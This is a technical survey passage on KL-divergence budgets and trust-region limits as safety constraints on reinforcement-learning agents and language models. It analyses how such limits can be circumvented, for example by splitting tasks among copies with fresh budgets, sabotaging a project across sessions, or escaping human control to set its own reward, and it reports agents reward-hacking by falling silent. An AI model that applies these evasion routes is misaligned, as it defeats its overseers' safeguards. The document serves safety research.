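Probability ratios multiply across steps, while KL divergence, measured in nats, adds, so the ratio can grow exponentially with episode length. Suppose an agent quantilizes separately at each of 20 steps, sampling from the best half of its options each time. It can double an action's probability at every step, making a trajectory up to 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the reference policy. A quantilizer that ranks whole episodes with the same q of 0.5 can only double the trajectory's probability.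 To keep the ratio over 20 steps to at most 2, the step-by-step agent would need q = 0.966, discarding only the worst 3.4% of its options each time. Over 1,000 steps, it could discard only the worst 0.07% each time.

Episode length still matters under a fixed total budget, because the base risk usually grows with the episode. If the reference has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm at each step, its base risk is one in a million over 1,000 steps and one in 10,000 over 100,000 steps. A budget of 1 nat then permits harm in 9.5% of the shorter episodes and 16% of the longer ones.

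### Limits on each training update

Trust-region methods also cap a KL divergence, but they do it to keep each policy update reliable. Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many small updates, each based on episodes that the previous policy produced. These episodes are a poor guide to a new policy that behaves very differently. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the previous one for its episodes to be a good guide.

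The calculation uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward it leads to than the previous policy's average in the same state. The new policy's gain in expected reward equals the total advantage of its actions, averaged over the states it visits. Those states aren't known before the update, so the update uses the states the previous policy visited. This gives a surrogate L, which is accurate for very small changes to the policy and less accurate for larger ones.

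Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), bound the error. With J for expected discounted reward, γ for the discount factor and ε for the largest advantage of any action, positive or negative, they prove that

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − ( 4εγ / (1 − γ)² ) · maxₛ KL( π_old(· | s) ‖ π_new(· | s) )

If the new policy equals the old one, both sides equal J(π_old), so an update that maximizes the right-hand side can't reduce the expected reward.

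One of their proofs shows why episode length matters so much. If both policies run side by side and choose different actions at each step with probability at most α, the surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement but ignores how later ones interact with it. The error therefore comes from episodes with at least two disagreements, and the number of pairs of steps where these could occur grows with the square of the episode's length. In the bound, 1/(1 − γ) stands in for the length, since it is roughly the number of steps that still count after discounting.

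For γ = 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps, the penalty is 39,600ε per nat. Schulman and colleagues note that such a large penalty would make the updates tiny. TRPO instead caps the KL, averaged over the states the old policy visits, at δ. This cap no longer guarantees that every update is an improvement. In experiments with simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots, they set δ to 0.01 nats, and the cap worked better than a fixed penalty, which failed to get the hopper and the walker to move forward.

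Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), extend the approach to constrained MDPs. Each update maximizes the surrogate for reward, while keeping a similar surrogate for the safety cost within its limit and the average KL within δ. They prove two bounds for a single update:

- the expected reward falls by at most √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²
- the expected cost exceeds its limit by at most √(2δ) · γε_C / (1 − γ)²

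Here ε is the largest average advantage of the new policy's actions in any state, and ε_C is the same quantity for cost. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, each bound is about 1,400 times its ε. If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the cost bound is uninformative once ε_C passes 0.07. Lowering γ to 0.9 reduces the multiplier to about 13.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends these guarantees to limits on the probability of a high cost, and finds the same weakness, that the bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ also shrinks. Like CPO's bound, it ignores errors in estimating the advantages. Achiam and colleagues accept that CPO can take a bad step and break the constraint. CPO then uses the next update only to reduce the cost.

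In experiments, CPO still kept the cost close to its limit. A fixed penalty on the cost was much harder to set. For a four-legged robot rewarded for running in a circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to huge costs, while a weight of 5 stopped the robot from learning to earn any reward. CPO's safety comes from the explicit cost, while the KL cap only keeps the estimates of reward and cost reliable from one update to the next.

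### Why many small updates can end far away

TRPO and CPO measure KL from the previous policy, which changes after every update, so neither limits how far training can eventually move the agent from the original reference.

The total divergence can grow faster than the sum of the updates. Suppose a robot's steering angle follows a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation, and training shifts only the average. The KL divergence between two such policies is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. An update capped at 0.01 nats can shift the average by 0.14 standard deviations. After 100 such updates in the same direction, the shift is 14 standard deviations and the divergence from the original policy is 100 nats for a single steering decision, while the divergences of the individual updates add up to only 1 nat. After 1,000 updates, the divergence from the original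 policy is 10,000 nats.

Training for language models often uses two baselines at once. In the usual methods for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, a KL penalty measures the divergence from a fixed reference model, while a separate mechanism discourages large changes from the model that wrote the current batch of answers (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *The Path Not Taken*). Some methods set the weight of the penalty to zero, which leaves only the second limit. Zhu and colleagues describe each update as being on a "one-step KL leash". This limit may be tight, but the baseline it is measured from moves with every update.

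TRPO and CPO also use opposite directions of KL, with KL(old ‖ new) in TRPO and KL(new ‖ old) in CPO. This makes little difference to their guarantees. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the proof needs only a limit on total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality provides from either direction. The direction does matter for an episode KL budget, because only a limit on KL(agent ‖ reference) stops the agent from doing things the reference never does.

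### Error bounds for long texts

The squared-length factor becomes a serious problem when a language model writes thousands of tokens. In their paper on Trust Region Masking, Li and colleagues study the gap between the model that generates the text and the model that training updates. These should be nearly the same, but generation and training often run on different software, with different rounding errors. The generating model may also be a few updates behind. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, a tiny rounding error can change which parts process the token.

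A text of T tokens receives a reward between 0 and 1. The error is the difference between the true change in expected reward and the change that the surrogate predicts. The bound on each token's contribution to this error depends on how much the two models differ in their probabilities for that token and for the text before it. The classical bound lets the difference over the preceding text grow by the same amount at every token. If δ is the largest KL divergence at any token, summing over the text gives an error of at most T(T − 1)δ.

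The chain rule gives a better bound. The KL divergence between the two distributions over the first t − 1 tokens is at most (t − 1)δ, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance grows no faster than the square root of t. Another bound uses D, the KL divergence over the whole text, at every position. The table gives the results for 4,096 tokens, δ = 0.0001 and D = 0.01.

| Bound | Formula | Largest possible error |
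|---|---|---|
| Classical | T(T − 1)δ | 1,677 |
| From the KL of the text so far | (4/3) T^(3/2) δ | 35.0 |
| From the KL of the whole text | 2T √(δD) | 8.2 |

All three values are vacuous, because the expected reward can't change by more than 1. Under the last bound, the theorem guarantees a real improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 8.2. Measuring total variation directly, instead of inferring it from KL, reduces the 8.2 to 4.1 in Li and colleagues' example. Their figures for 4,096 tokens don't support their description of the guarantees as non-vacuous for long tasks.

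The value of 8.2 also assumes that D, the divergence over the whole text, is 0.01 nats. A cap of 0.0001 nats on every token doesn't guarantee this, because it allows a total of 0.41 nats. With D = 0.41, the last bound rises to 52, which is worse than the one above it. If D grows in proportion to the length, the last bound also grows as T^(3/2). The second bound falls below 1 at this length only if the largest divergence at any token is less than about three millionths of a nat.

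### A small total can hide a large step

All of these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, and Li and colleagues prove that this can be large even when the total divergence is small. Suppose the two models differ by 1 nat in one context and agree everywhere else. If the generating model reaches that context with probability p, the total divergence is p nats. As p shrinks, the total approaches zero while the largest divergence stays at 1 nat.

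An episode KL budget has the same gap, as in the earlier example of a state that the agent reaches in only 1% of its episodes. This matters if such rare states are emergencies. A cap on every step limits the total, but only to T times the cap. Designers who worry about both sudden and gradual departures therefore need both limits.

Li and colleagues found some support for this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Their method, Trust Region Masking, computes the exact KL divergence at each token and leaves a text out of the update if the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. A variant applies the threshold to the average over the text. Either version kept training stable with a strict threshold, but with looser thresholds training was stable only when the two were combined.

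Masking doesn't force the models to stay close, however, because leaving a text out of an update doesn't change how either model behaves. The error bound applies only if every context the generating model can reach is within the threshold, in which case masking removes nothing. Li and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the share of accepted texts to check whether this condition holds. A high share suggests that it does but doesn't prove it, because the surrogate may be most wrong on the few rejected texts.

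Text length also affects masking. If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the method accepts 66% of texts with 4,096 tokens but under 2% of texts ten times as long. The model would then learn mostly from short answers. To reduce this bias, Li and colleagues propose variants that average a measure of error over the text.

### EPIC and the ratio of the text so far

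Many training methods for language models limit updates by clipping, which is simpler than a KL constraint. For each token in a sampled text, they divide its probability under the new model by its probability under the old one. Once this ratio passes a set limit in the direction the reward favours, moving it further does not increase the training objective.

Clipping each token separately misses gradual drift. If an update makes every token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely, a typical limit of 20% never takes effect, although the whole answer is now about 21,000 times as likely. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead clips according to the cumulative ratio, the product of the tokens' new-to-old probability ratios up to that point. It shows that weighting each token's advantage by this ratio gives the exact change in expected reward, so no separate correction is needed when the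 updated policy visits different states.

EPIC derives its limits on the cumulative ratio r from the function φ(r) = r − 1 − log r. Averaged over texts from the old model, φ(r) equals KL(old ‖ new) for the text so far. EPIC is designed to keep this KL below tδ after t tokens, a bound that grows in proportion to length. For each sampled text, it sets φ(r) equal to tδ divided by the typical probability that the old model gave to the tokens, then solves for the highest and lowest allowed ratios.

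With the settings in the experiments and a typical token probability of 0.5, the upper limit on the cumulative ratio is about 6.9 after 1,000 tokens, which the answer in the example would far exceed. After 16,384 tokens, the longest answer allowed, the limit is about 71. This limit grows roughly in proportion to length, whereas a fixed limit on each token's ratio allows the cumulative ratio to grow exponentially.

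But a policy can still exceed these limits. Li, Wu and colleagues give an example in which the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and only the first is better than average. Once clipping has taken effect for both actions, the objective is flat, so a new policy that takes the second action 10% of the time scores the same as one that takes it once in a million times. Yet KL(old ‖ new) is 0.5 nats in the 10% case and 6.2 nats in the one-in-a-million case. The flat objective doesn't reward further movement, but it doesn't move the policy back either, and updates based on other texts could still move it further.

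EPIC also replaces the old model with the current one at the start of every training iteration. Like TRPO, it limits the change from a recent version of the agent rather than the total change since training began.

| Method | Direction of KL | What the limit applies to | When the baseline changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | old ‖ new | Average over states | Every update |
| CPO | new ‖ old | Average over states | Every update |
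| Trust Region Masking | generating ‖ trained | Each token of a text used for training | When a newer model generates the texts |
| EPIC | old ‖ new | The text so far, in proportion to its length | Every training iteration |
| Episode KL budget | agent ‖ reference | The whole episode | Never |

Li, Wu and colleagues tested EPIC on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the model averaged 39.3% with EPIC, 32.8% with a method that clips whole answers and 28.7% with a standard method that clips each token. Limiting the cumulative ratio seems to help training when the data come from a slightly outdated model. They didn't test whether this limit prevents harmful behaviour.

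### Where an episode ends

A fixed budget stops total KL divergence from growing with length only within an episode, so its effect depends heavily on where designers set the episode's boundaries. An agent that runs n episodes with a budget of B nats each can use nB nats in all. By the chain rule, these episodes can be treated as one long episode, so resetting the budget each time lets the total grow with length, as a per-step cap does.

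Suppose a coding agent works on a project in four sessions and can sabotage it only by taking a particular step in each one. The reference policy takes each step independently with probability 0.01, so it sabotages the project with probability one in 100 million. If each session has its own limit of 5 nats, the agent can sabotage the project with certainty, because taking each step with certainty uses only 4.6 nats. If the limit is 5 nats for the whole project, the probability of sabotage is at most about 30%.

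Quantilizers have the same problem. If the agent quantilizes each session separately with q = 0.01, it can make each step 100 times as likely, and so make the sabotage certain. If it quantilizes the whole project with the same q, the probability of sabotage is at most one in a million.

Separate budgets are more reasonable when a harm begins and ends within one session, as with the individual trades in the earlier example. The bound for one session then applies to each, and multiplying it by the number of sessions bounds the expected number of harms. Separate budgets fail when an agent can build up a harm over several sessions, for example by leaving files for itself or gradually gaining access to more systems.

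Changing the reference policy also restarts the budget. If designers train an agent with a budget of 10 nats and then make that agent the new reference, the next agent can move another 10 nats away. For the steering robot, each round could shift the average by 4.5 standard deviations, and after ten rounds the policy could be 1,000 nats from the original for a single steering decision. Some developers reset the reference model while training language models.

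An agent that can decide where an episode ends has another way around the limit. If it can divide a task into ten subtasks and pass each to a copy of itself with a fresh budget, it can use ten times as much KL. Designers can prevent this by making all the copies share one budget and including the remaining budget in the state each copy receives.

Agents that run indefinitely are still a problem, because any fixed budget per episode, however small, eventually adds up to more than any total the designers choose. The designers could keep the total finite by halving the budget each episode, so that an agent with 10 nats for its lifetime gets 5 in the first episode and 2.5 in the second. But by the tenth episode it would have only 0.01 nats, and would have to copy the reference policy almost exactly.

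## Theory: what the budget guarantees when the reference policy is learned

The bounds so far assume that the reference policy is exactly the trusted one. In practice, the reference is often a model that imitates human demonstrators imperfectly, and the budget limits divergence only from that model.

### Two small divergences that don't combine

Write P_T for the distribution of trajectories under the trusted policy. The agent's divergence from it is

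KL(P ‖ P_T) = KL(P ‖ P₀) + E[ log( P₀(τ) / P_T(τ) ) ]

The budget caps the first term on the right. The second term is the amount by which the reference overestimates the trusted policy's probabilities, averaged over the agent's episodes. Training doesn't limit this term because it minimizes KL(P_T ‖ P₀), which averages over the trusted policy's episodes and so gives almost no weight to overestimates of things that policy never does.

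In a two-outcome example from Cohen and colleagues, the trusted policy never takes some action, the reference takes it with probability 0.005, and the agent copies the reference. The KL divergence is 0.005 nats from the trusted policy to the reference and zero from the agent to the reference. But from the agent to the trusted policy it is infinite, and it would be for any positive probability, however small. KL therefore doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which would limit this divergence to the sum of the other two.

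The training objective also barely penalizes such errors. Suppose a harm never occurs under the trusted policy, but the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000 per episode. Reducing this to one in a million improves the objective by only 0.001 nats per episode, but doubles the KL needed to make the harm certain, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats.

Designers can't easily train in the other direction. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that computing the divergence from agent to expert requires access to the expert's policy, while demonstrations are enough to estimate the divergence from expert to agent. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) fits a neural network policy to recorded data that contains no unsafe states, and warns that this policy may still give those states positive probability. It therefore uses the policy only to constrain another one, which it trains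 on the same data.

### How a Bayesian imitator predicts

To find out how much an agent can exploit these overestimates, Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealized learner called Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that could predict the demonstrators' next action. A program of n bits starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. After each demonstrated action, the learner multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

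If a program has weight w, this average gives every future sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the program gives it. So if a 100-bit program describes the trusted policy, the imitator predicts that policy very well, and the total KL divergence from the trusted policy to the imitator is at most about 100 bits, or 69 nats, however many steps follow.

The same property helps an agent with a KL budget. If a policy has weight w, the agent can follow it for the rest of the episode using at most log(1/w) nats.

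### A near-optimal policy for a fixed number of bits

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues shows that policies with very high proxy reward can have a surprisingly large weight. It concerns an event that has never happened before, such as the agent being about to send an email to the White House. Write K(·) for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. When the event first happens, pick any target v below the highest expected proxy reward still achievable. Then some policy earns more than v, and its KL divergence from the imitator is at most

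Δ = K(reward) + K(event) + K(v × probability of the history) + d bits

The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. In nats, the limit is 0.69Δ. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 where it should multiply, but the proof gives Δ bits.)

The third term is there because the policy comes from a search for any policy worth more than v. The search can only calculate values multiplied by the probability that the learner gave to the history so far, so it needs v multiplied by that probability as an input. One can set v slightly below the optimum, at a value that makes this product easy to describe.

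The proof modifies each program that predicts the demonstrators by adding a clause that runs the original program until the event happens and the near-optimal policy afterwards. The clause adds at most Δ bits, so the modified program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no demonstration can change the ratio of their weights. When it happens, the modified programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict the near-optimal policy. The agent can therefore follow that policy with a KL divergence of at most Δ bits.

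None of this depends on how many steps follow the event. The episode's length matters only because the description of the reward has to include it, and a round number like a million can be described in very few bits.

Suppose Δ is 40 bits, or 28 nats. An agent with that budget can pursue the proxy reward almost without restriction after the event, whether a hundred steps remain or a million. A smaller budget still allows this in some episodes. A mixture of the two behaviours does at least as well here as the binary KL bound, so an agent with 10 nats can switch to the near-optimal policy in about 38% of episodes.

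The theorem doesn't show that the near-optimal policy is harmful, but Cohen and colleagues argue separately that it is harmful in a setting where the agent can get the highest lasting reward only by escaping human control and setting its own reward. If they are right, a budget of Δ bits can't prevent the harm, because the best policy within the budget earns at least as much reward as the policy in the theorem.

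### Why more demonstrations help only slowly

The limit doesn't depend directly on the number of demonstrations. More data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

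The proof uses events of the form "step T has arrived". Describing such an event takes about as many bits as describing the number T. After 3,141,592 steps, the agent could wait for step 10 million, which is easier to describe than the current step. Much larger numbers, such as 10 to the power of a billion, also have short descriptions. While it waits, the agent can copy the imitator and use none of its budget.

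This result is less worrying for episodes of limited length, since the agent can't wait for a step after the episode ends. But an episode can contain other kinds of novelty. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### Would another distance work?

Total variation distance does obey the triangle inequality, so capping it and using an accurate imitator would limit the agent's distance from the trusted policy. But such a cap fails even with a perfect reference, because the agent raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy reward.

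The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy under the cap raised the probability of an action that isn't optimal. It must then have raised the probability of some trajectory that starts with this action. The agent could move a little probability from that trajectory to one that starts with a better action and continues optimally. Removing the probability reduces the distance by the amount moved, and adding it to the other trajectory increases the distance by at most the same amount. The agent would get more reward and still be within the cap, so the original policy wasn't the best.

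Moving a given amount of probability onto a trajectory uses more of the KL budget the rarer that trajectory is under the reference policy. For example, moving 1% of the probability onto a one-in-a-trillion trajectory uses 0.22 nats.

Limiting the worst-case probability ratio does not solve the problem either. The proof of Theorem 1 shows that no sequence of actions is more than 2^Δ times as likely under the near-optimal policy as under the imitator, so a ratio limit of 2^Δ also allows that policy.

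One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper suggests applying the KL penalty at several scales, for example to high-level summaries as well as tokens. This could help only if the reference for summaries came from somewhere else, such as a separate model trained on summaries of human texts. Summaries of the reference's own texts wouldn't help because, by the data-processing inequality, summaries of the agent's texts can't diverge more from them than the texts themselves diverge.

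### An imitator that doesn't overestimate

The formula at the start of this section suggests a different solution, which is to ensure that the reference never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted policy does. The second term then can't be positive, so the budget also limits divergence from the trusted policy.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator with this property. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weight, and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

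For example, suppose an imitator of customer-service staff has three models, and α is 0.001, so it keeps all three.

| | Weight | Reply | Refund | Delete account | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | |
| Model B | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | |
| Model C | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | |
| Bayesian average | | 0.659 | 0.339 | 0.002 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

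An agent needs a KL budget of 6.2 nats to delete the account with certainty when its reference policy is the Bayesian average, but no finite budget allows it when the reference is the pessimistic imitator.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this works whenever the true model of the demonstrator is among those the imitator keeps. The minimum is then at most the true probability of every action. Replacing the true probability with a smaller number in the denominator of the log ratio can only increase it, so

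KL(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ trusted policy)

Any agent within B nats of the imitator is therefore within B nats of the trusted policy. The probability that the imitator ever drops the true model is at most α divided by that model's initial weight. To keep this bound below 1%, α must be less than a hundredth of that weight.

This restores the guarantees that hold for an exact reference, including their weaknesses. The budget entirely rules out only harms the trusted policy never causes.

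### What pessimism costs

The imitator may ask for help often. In the example, Model C has a weight of only 1% but causes a request in 20% of decisions. Setting α to 0.05 would exclude Model C and halve the requests. But if Model C were the true model, the imitator would then overestimate the probability of a reply, and the guarantee would fail.

An agent that never asks for help also uses up its budget. The imitator's probabilities in the example sum to 0.8, so such an agent uses at least log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, per decision, and can make at most 44 decisions with 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, and recommend that it then ask a human.

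The requests become rarer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubed request probabilities over all time is finite. This bound still allows an unlimited number of requests. For example, if the probability at step t were 1/√t, the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

They also simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the travel agent. There were 20 runs, each with 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubed request probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the theorem is of little use for predicting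 how often a real system would ask.

The approach also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models considered. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, and offer no general method for choosing α. With a class as broad as all programs, finding the minimum is intractable. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

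Another objection is that an agent limited to what its demonstrators might do can't do much that they couldn't. A commenter on LessWrong answers that if designers can extrapolate the reward to a new situation, they can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The reply is that reward may extrapolate further than behaviour, since people can sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if they wouldn't take any of the intermediate steps themselves. Cohen and colleagues accept that the method may limit superhuman performance but hope for "decently" superhuman agents, which seems plausible if choosing well among ordinary human actions is enough for the task.

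### Do neural networks behave like this?

Language models resemble the Bayesian imitator in that their initial training also minimizes the divergence from the data to the model. They may also share its bias toward simple explanations. Ebtekar and Cohen cite work from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that deep neural networks succeed partly because they approximate Solomonoff induction.

But the theorem relies on Solomonoff induction putting no limit on how long its programs run, which lets some of them search for a near-optimal policy at every step. A network does a limited amount of computation per token and may be unable to predict what such a search would choose. If so, the KL divergence from the network of an agent following the near-optimal policy would keep growing throughout the episode.

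The reward must also have a short description. It plausibly does when the agent observes its reward and the program only has to add it up. If the reward comes from a separate neural network whose scores the agent doesn't see during the episode, describing it could take billions of bits, and the theorem's limit would be far too high to be useful.

The argument therefore applies most directly to simple behaviour, such as repeating one response. A language model can easily continue such a pattern, and the pattern may happen to earn a high proxy reward. Cohen and colleagues tested this part of the argument with a language model, but not the claim that near-optimal policies are generally simple. They thought the systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure.

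### Using novelty as a warning

Ebtekar and Cohen turn the problem with novel events into a safety mechanism. Their agent has no KL budget. It maximizes expected reward using a Solomonoff-style model of its environment and hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected value falls to −1 or below. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model also allows a large negative reward, −L. In familiar situations, experience makes such a loss seem very unlikely. After a simple unprecedented event, the agent can't rule out programs that predict −L from then on, so its expected value drops and the mentor takes over.

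They prove that if L is at least 2^(K(event) + C), for some constant C, the agent's own optimization never causes the event before a mentor has. If short programs describe the mentors, the event can be "an action no mentor would take", which gives a guarantee like the pessimistic imitator's.

Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the required L, and the limit on the expected number of safety handovers is proportional to L. The agent also treats beneficial novelty as dangerous, and nobody can compute its model exactly. The agent might build a successor without the safeguard, and a mentor might be unable to prevent this.

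*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simpler test of novelty. Its agent acts alone when the current state is close to ones it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. This test doesn't require a search over programs, but it does require a distance measure under which nearby states call for similar actions.

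### Approximations for existing models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method similar to the pessimistic imitator, but it works with any models whose output probabilities can be computed. The method picks one of k models at random and samples an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. After R rejections, it gives no answer. When s = 1, the numerator is the same minimum that the pessimistic imitator uses.

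The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. With R = 10, if those models average one unsafe output in a million, the method's probability of an unsafe output is at most one in 100,000. But Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may agree so little on probabilities that the method often gives no answer. Models trained on similar data could also share the same overestimates in new situations, which would raise the average risk that the bound multiplies by R. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that tracks acceptance probabilities after failed draws and excludes models it identifies as unsafe.

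Another approach measures the reference's risk without assuming that it matches the demonstrators. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) run a safe policy and record how often it violates a constraint. They reweight these records by the probability ratio between a new policy and the safe one to estimate the new policy's risk. They then search from cautious limits on this ratio to find the loosest limit that keeps the estimated risk, plus a safety margin, within the user's tolerance. Their guarantee holds for finite samples and doesn't require the correct model class.

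This works best for failures common enough to measure, such as false claims in medical answers, one of Prinster and colleagues' test cases. It can't establish that a very rare harm is rare enough. Even if the harm doesn't occur in 10,000 episodes, its base risk could easily be one in 10,000, and a quantilizer with a budget of 10 nats could then cause it in every episode.

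## Controlled experiments with limits on whole episodes

The theory gives the maximum harm possible within a KL budget, but a trained agent may never find the policy that causes it. Experiments can show what trained agents do under a limit.

### A teacher with a KL budget

Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a small classifier scored how positive the wording was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The episode ended when the transcript, including the student's words, reached 256 tokens. The reference policy was also Mixtral, predicting what the teacher would say next. Maximizing positive replies is not the goal of teaching, although such replies may well accompany good teaching in ordinary conversations.

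The usual fixed penalty per nat didn't work. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning much. Cohen and colleagues therefore built the limit into the agent's network. For each token, the network outputs a preferred distribution and a fraction between 0 and 1. Multiplying the fraction by the remaining budget gives the KL divergence allowed for that token. The program mixes the preferred distribution with Mixtral's in the proportion that produces that divergence, samples a token, and subtracts the token's realized log ratio from the budget.

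Subtracting realized log ratios from the budget doesn't strictly cap the expected total KL divergence. Suppose an agent with 1 nat left uses all of it to raise a token's probability from 1% to 36%. If it draws the token, it has exceeded its budget by 2.6 nats and has to follow the reference policy from then on. If it doesn't, the realized log ratio is negative, so its budget grows to 1.4 nats, which it can use later. This brings its expected total to about 1.9 nats. Subtracting each step's exact KL divergence instead would prevent this.

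Each run lasted six million steps, and the budget rose from zero to its final value over the first half. Three runs had a final budget of 20 nats and four had 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable if the question is what a well-optimized agent does, but the results then describe six agents selected partly for high reward.

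### How silence became cheap

The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher's turn was empty, the student's reply was often empty too, and the classifier scored an empty reply a neutral 0.5. A cheerful reply scores higher, but empty exchanges are short, so many more of them fit into 256 tokens. For example, if a silent exchange takes 10 tokens and an ordinary one takes 50, silence scores a total of about 12.5 per episode, while perfect cheerfulness scores about 5.

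The reference policy, Mixtral, is unlikely to be silent at first, but it tends to continue whatever pattern is already in the transcript. Suppose it gives the first empty turn a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 20, the third 1 in 2, and each later one 99%. An agent that is always silent then uses 10.6 nats on the first three turns and only 0.2 nats on the next 20. These probabilities are invented, but the agents' actual KL use followed the same pattern. In the proof of Cohen and colleagues' theorem, an agent similarly uses KL once to switch to a simple policy that the reference then continues.

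With a limit of 20 nats, the agents could make silence reliable. They also switched the transcript from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges. This again used KL mainly at the moment of switching. A limit of 10 nats was too low for the agents to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but they still used almost all of it on making silence more likely, with moderate success.

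The network's design may have encouraged some of this early use of the budget. At the start of training, its target was to use a sixteenth of the remaining budget on each token, which would use up half the budget in about 11 tokens. But training could change that fraction, and early silence has a clear advantage because it leaves more of the episode to collect the reward.

Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents with episodes of 512 tokens and the same total budgets. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the average KL available per token had halved. In the earlier loan example, a fixed total became more restrictive per decision as the episode grew, because the agent had to use KL on every decision. Here it did not, because the reference itself continued the behaviour after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that people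 who train language models should think about total KL rather than KL per token.

They also argue that the agents moved further from real conversations than from Mixtral. Ten nats are enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep saying nothing to a student who was talking to them. This is plausible, but nobody measured how often real teachers do this. The argument is also weaker for an agent that isn't always silent, because an agent that falls silent in half of its episodes could be within 10 nats of a process in which this happens once in two billion conversations.

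Cohen and colleagues assessed quality by having another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred each side.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agents against Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat agents against 10-nat agents | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

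The 95% confidence intervals are about 2 to 5 percentage points either way, which implies around 300 comparisons per row. They don't account for differences between training runs, and there were only three runs at each budget. The experiment also included no agent trained without a limit, so it shows that a budget of 10 nats failed to preserve good teaching, but not how much worse the teacher would have been with no budget.

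Mixtral 8x7B came out in December 2023, and much stronger models were available by the time Cohen and colleagues published the work at a conference in 2025. A newer reference model might give the first silent turn a lower probability, so that turn would add more to the total KL divergence. But a model that picks up patterns from fewer examples would make the later turns add less, so the net effect is hard to predict. The optimizer was also weak by current standards, since it trained only a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations, but it still found the exploit.

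### Holding a stronger model near a licensed one

Anchored Decoding (He et al., ICML 2026) enforces a limit without training. To limit copying from copyrighted books, it keeps a strong model that may have memorized them close to the openly licensed reference described earlier, here called the safe model.

At each token, the method looks for the distribution closest to the strong model that is still within the allowance kₜ of the safe one:

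minimize KL( p ‖ p_strong ) subject to KL( p ‖ p_safe ) ≤ kₜ

The solution is a weighted geometric mean, in which each token's probability is proportional to

p_safe^(1−β) · p_strong^β

A numerical search finds the weight β. If the strong model is already within the allowance, β is 1 and the method uses that model unchanged. If the allowance is zero, β is 0 and the safe model chooses the token.

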